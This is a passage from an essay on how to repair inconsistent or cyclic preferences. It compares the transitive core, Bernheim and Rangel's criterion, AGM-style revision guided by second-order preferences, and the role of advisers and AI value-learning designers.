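- If it survives in every set of three options that contains them, it survives in the whole set.

If an agent prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, the core cannot rank a above b, because c is at least as good as a but not at least as good as b. The other two preferences fail for the same reason, so the core ranks nothing. No rule that meets the first and third conditions can keep any of the three preferences. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a leaves the cycle unchanged, so a rule that keeps one preference must keep all three, and its result is then not transitive.

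The core does better when a cycle has a more obvious cause. In the earlier example, an agent ranks 20 options in order except that it prefers option 20 to option 1. Every one of its 190 preferences belongs to some cycle, but the core still ranks options 2 to 19 in order, keeping 153 preferences and dropping only the 37 that involve option 1 or option 20.

The core can break intransitive ties, as in the example of the thousand cups of coffee. Suppose the drinker prefers less sugar but notices only differences of more than 100 grains. She is indifferent between cups with 200 and 201 grains. But she prefers the 200-grain cup to one with 301 grains, and is indifferent between the 201-grain cup and the 301-grain one. The core therefore ranks 200 above 201, and it ranks all thousand cups in the same way. This is impressive if she simply can't taste small differences, but if she doesn't care about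 them, the core has given her preferences she never had.

Another cautious rule is the rival to the swaps preference that Bernheim and Rangel (2009) proposed in *Beyond revealed preference*: x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. They call this the most discerning criterion that never overrules choice. One could also compute all the repairs at the smallest edit distance and keep only what they have in common. The three rules give different results when the agent has chosen only between pairs:

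| Preferences | Transitive core | Shared by all nearest repairs | Criterion of Bernheim and Rangel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle of a, b and c | No ranking | No ranking | The whole cycle |
| 1 to 20 in order, but 20 over 1 | 2 to 19 in order | 1 to 20 in order | All 190 preferences, cycles included |
| Cups of coffee | All cups | Only cups more than 100 grains apart | Only cups more than 100 grains apart |

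When the agent chooses only between pairs of options, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion keeps the cycles, because it never overrules a choice and so never drops a preference. Breaking them requires choices from larger menus. If the agent with the cycle picks a from a menu of all three, c no longer ranks above a, because the agent has chosen a when c was available. The rankings of a over b and b over c survive, leaving a and c unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion produces no cycles under weak assumptions, but in this example removing the cycle depends entirely on the single choice from the full menu.

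Cautious rules often leave an agent with few preferences to act on. In niplav's example with seven options, the 49 nearest repairs agree only that a ranks above b and c above d, which are the two original preferences outside the cycle. If someone's preferences among three job offers form a cycle, all of these rules leave the offers unranked. That need not expose her to a money pump if she plans carefully, but she still has to take a job, and the rules don't help her decide which one.

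The transitive core does worse when the original preferences have gaps. Suppose an agent prefers a to b and b to c, but hasn't compared a with c. The core drops both preferences even though there is no cycle, because the agent ranks b at least as high as c but hasn't ranked a at least as high as c. Nishimura shows that no rule can meet all six conditions if such gaps are allowed.

The core also doesn't help with the Allais choices, because they contain no cycle. A cautious rule for this case could keep the rankings common to every repair. Both ways of restoring independence rank A1 above A2 and B1 above B2, but they differ on A1 versus B1 and A2 versus B2, the two choices she faces.

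### Letting the agent decide which preferences yield

An agent may have views about its own preferences that can settle such conflicts. A smoker may prefer smoking to abstaining, yet wish that she preferred to abstain. Her wish is a second-order preference, or meta-preference. A repair that follows this wish may differ from one that keeps her strongest preferences, since her desire to smoke may be the strongest one she has. Philosophers and economists, among them Richard Jeffrey, Harry Frankfurt and Amartya Sen, have discussed conflicts between preferences and meta-preferences in connection with weakness of will and moral commitment.

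Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, turn Sen's suggestion that people can rank their own preferences into a procedure. They borrow from a theory of belief revision named AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. In that theory, someone who learns something that contradicts her beliefs accepts the new information and gives up no more of her old beliefs than necessary. Haret and Wallner do the same with preferences:

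1. Accept the new preference, which has authority over the old ones.
2. Keep every old preference that is not in a cycle with it.
3. Go through the remaining direct preferences, between neighbours in the old ranking, from the most important to the least. Add each if it creates no cycle.

For example, an agent might rank three options 1, 2, 3 and then accept that 3 is better than 1. If its preference for 1 over 2 matters more to it than its preference for 2 over 3, the new ranking is 3, 1, 2. If the preference for 2 over 3 matters more, the ranking is 2, 3, 1. If they matter equally, the agent gives up both and keeps only the preference for 3 over 1. Haret and Wallner also prove a converse, that an agent whose revisions meet certain conditions acts as if it ranked its preferences by how much they matter to it. They stress that the agent should decide coherently, but they don't prescribe which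 preference it should give up.

Without such a ranking, keeping as many preferences as possible is rarely enough to single out one repair. Alechina, Liu and Logan, in *Efficient minimal preference change*, give the example of Alice, who ranks apples first, then pears, oranges and bananas. She learns that bananas are much healthier than apples and now prefers them. To accept the new preference, she must give up her old preference for apples over bananas and at least two others. She could drop her preferences for pears and oranges over bananas, which puts bananas first. Or she could drop her preferences for apples over pears and oranges, which puts apples last. The news about health seems to favour raising bananas, but both repairs give up three preferences.

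The algorithm of Alechina and colleagues always makes the first of these changes. It takes a number of steps proportional to the number of options and makes as small a change as possible. But an equally fast algorithm could lower apples instead. If Alice used the published algorithm without knowing this, a programmer's arbitrary choice would determine what she eats.

Second-order preferences can also conflict. Someone who prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a might rather keep the first preference than the second, the second than the third, and the third than the first. Her second-order preferences then form a cycle, so she cannot use Haret and Wallner's procedure, which requires a ranking. She could appeal to third-order preferences, but these may conflict too, and there are more of them. Each order compares pairs of comparisons from the order below, so four options give 6 first-order comparisons,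 15 second-order and 105 third-order.

The same difficulty arises in databases that contain contradictory facts. Bienvenu, Jean and colleagues (2025) let users write rules for which facts take priority, and found that the rules can produce cycles. They look for conditions that prevent cycles, and otherwise extract a set of priorities without them. For an agent's second-order preferences, that extraction would be another repair, and choosing one result over another would again require a reason.

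In practice the regress usually stops early, because few people have opinions about their third-order preferences. It may stop at a tie, where Haret and Wallner's procedure drops both preferences and leaves a gap. It may also stop at a second-order preference that deserves no special authority. A man who enjoys pop songs and wishes he preferred opera may only be repeating what his parents taught him. He still has to decide whether his wish or his enjoyment should yield, which is the same kind of question he started with.

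### Making up one's mind

Perhaps nothing about the agent determines the right repair before it makes one. Infante and colleagues read Savage's response to Allais this way. They see nothing wrong with his relying on his taste for the gift, but no reason to think his reflections led to the one correct answer. On their reading, he settled on preferences he could accept.

This kind of construction fits the reports of students who said the questions had changed what they wanted. Bernheim and colleagues found that low confidence in a choice sometimes reflects near-indifference or uncertainty about what matters, as we would expect if the preference were still unformed. Neither finding is conclusive, because someone can feel she is deciding what she wants when she is discovering what she already wanted.

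If a repair constructs preferences and nothing fixes the result in advance, it's unclear why any repair would be better than ranking the options alphabetically. Part of the answer is that most preferences are not in dispute. The shopper with cyclic preferences among Christmas ornaments has no reason to rank candles above them, and a repair that did so would ignore preferences she still has. She can also give reasons for ranking the ornaments one way rather than another, such as that she looks at the red balls most, even if those reasons would not have compelled her to choose that ranking.

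If she has no such reasons, she might as well draw lots. The ranking would then become hers only because she accepted it and then acted on it. So it matters who carries out the repair. Someone torn between law and music can make law her preference by committing to it, but an adviser can't do this for her by announcing that she prefers law. It also matters whether she keeps to the ranking. If a student settles on one ranking today and another next week, we can't infer from either decision what she will want afterwards.

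### Repairing on someone else's behalf

An adviser, doctor or designer often needs coherent preferences to work with and cannot wait for the other person to make up her mind. Infante and colleagues suggest that such professionals think of repairing preferences as regularisation. An economist whose model gives every worker one home must assign an address to people who have two or none, but doesn't claim to have discovered where they really live. Similarly, the doctor with the unconscious patient could use the fitted utilities as a workable summary of the patient's conflicting answers without claiming that they are her true preferences.

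The professional then chooses how to measure the size of a change, and that choice can decide the outcome. For the woman whose loop has strengths 3, 2 and 1, b can end up above c, level with it or below it, depending on the method and the scale. An adviser who earned a commission on c could pick the method that favours it and truthfully describe the result as the best fit to her preferences. niplav acknowledges that the right repair depends on the distance measure. No theorem determines which measure to use, so the person whose preferences are being repaired should have a say.

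She could choose the measure in advance, without seeing the rankings it would produce. That would prevent the adviser from picking a measure to get a particular ranking, but few people have views about measures such as least squares, and she might reject the result when she saw it. When only a few rankings are tied, it is usually better to show her all of them and let her pick. But the presentation can still influence her, just as the position of the cake influences Joe. The adviser could vary the order and check whether she picks the same ranking.

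When the adviser can't consult the agent, wrongly dismissing a choice as a mistake is usually worse than missing a real one. Bernheim and colleagues take this view of policies that override people's decisions, because people keep what they chose if a mistake goes unnoticed but lose it if their choice is wrongly judged a mistake. This favours acting on preferences that every plausible repair keeps and leaving the others open for as long as possible, though a doctor who must operate today can't leave much open.

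The problem is hardest for designers of AI systems that learn what people want from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system with no assumptions about human error has no safe option. Whatever it does, the result would be at least half as bad as the worst possible one under some reward function that fits the behaviour. The designers must therefore supply assumptions about which choices are mistakes, or decide whose judgement the system should learn them from.

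Some purposes don't require a repair. niplav lists several reasons for wanting to understand an agent with inconsistent preferences, including helping it, trading with it and predicting what it will do. For prediction, the inconsistent preferences are more useful than any corrected version, since the agent will act on them. Sugden proposes that economists judge policies by the opportunities they give people, whether or not people's choices are consistent. On his view, citizens may know that their choices depend on the context and still want those who act for them to respect those choices. A cafeteria director following this principle would offer both cake and fruit, without needing to find out which Joe really prefers.
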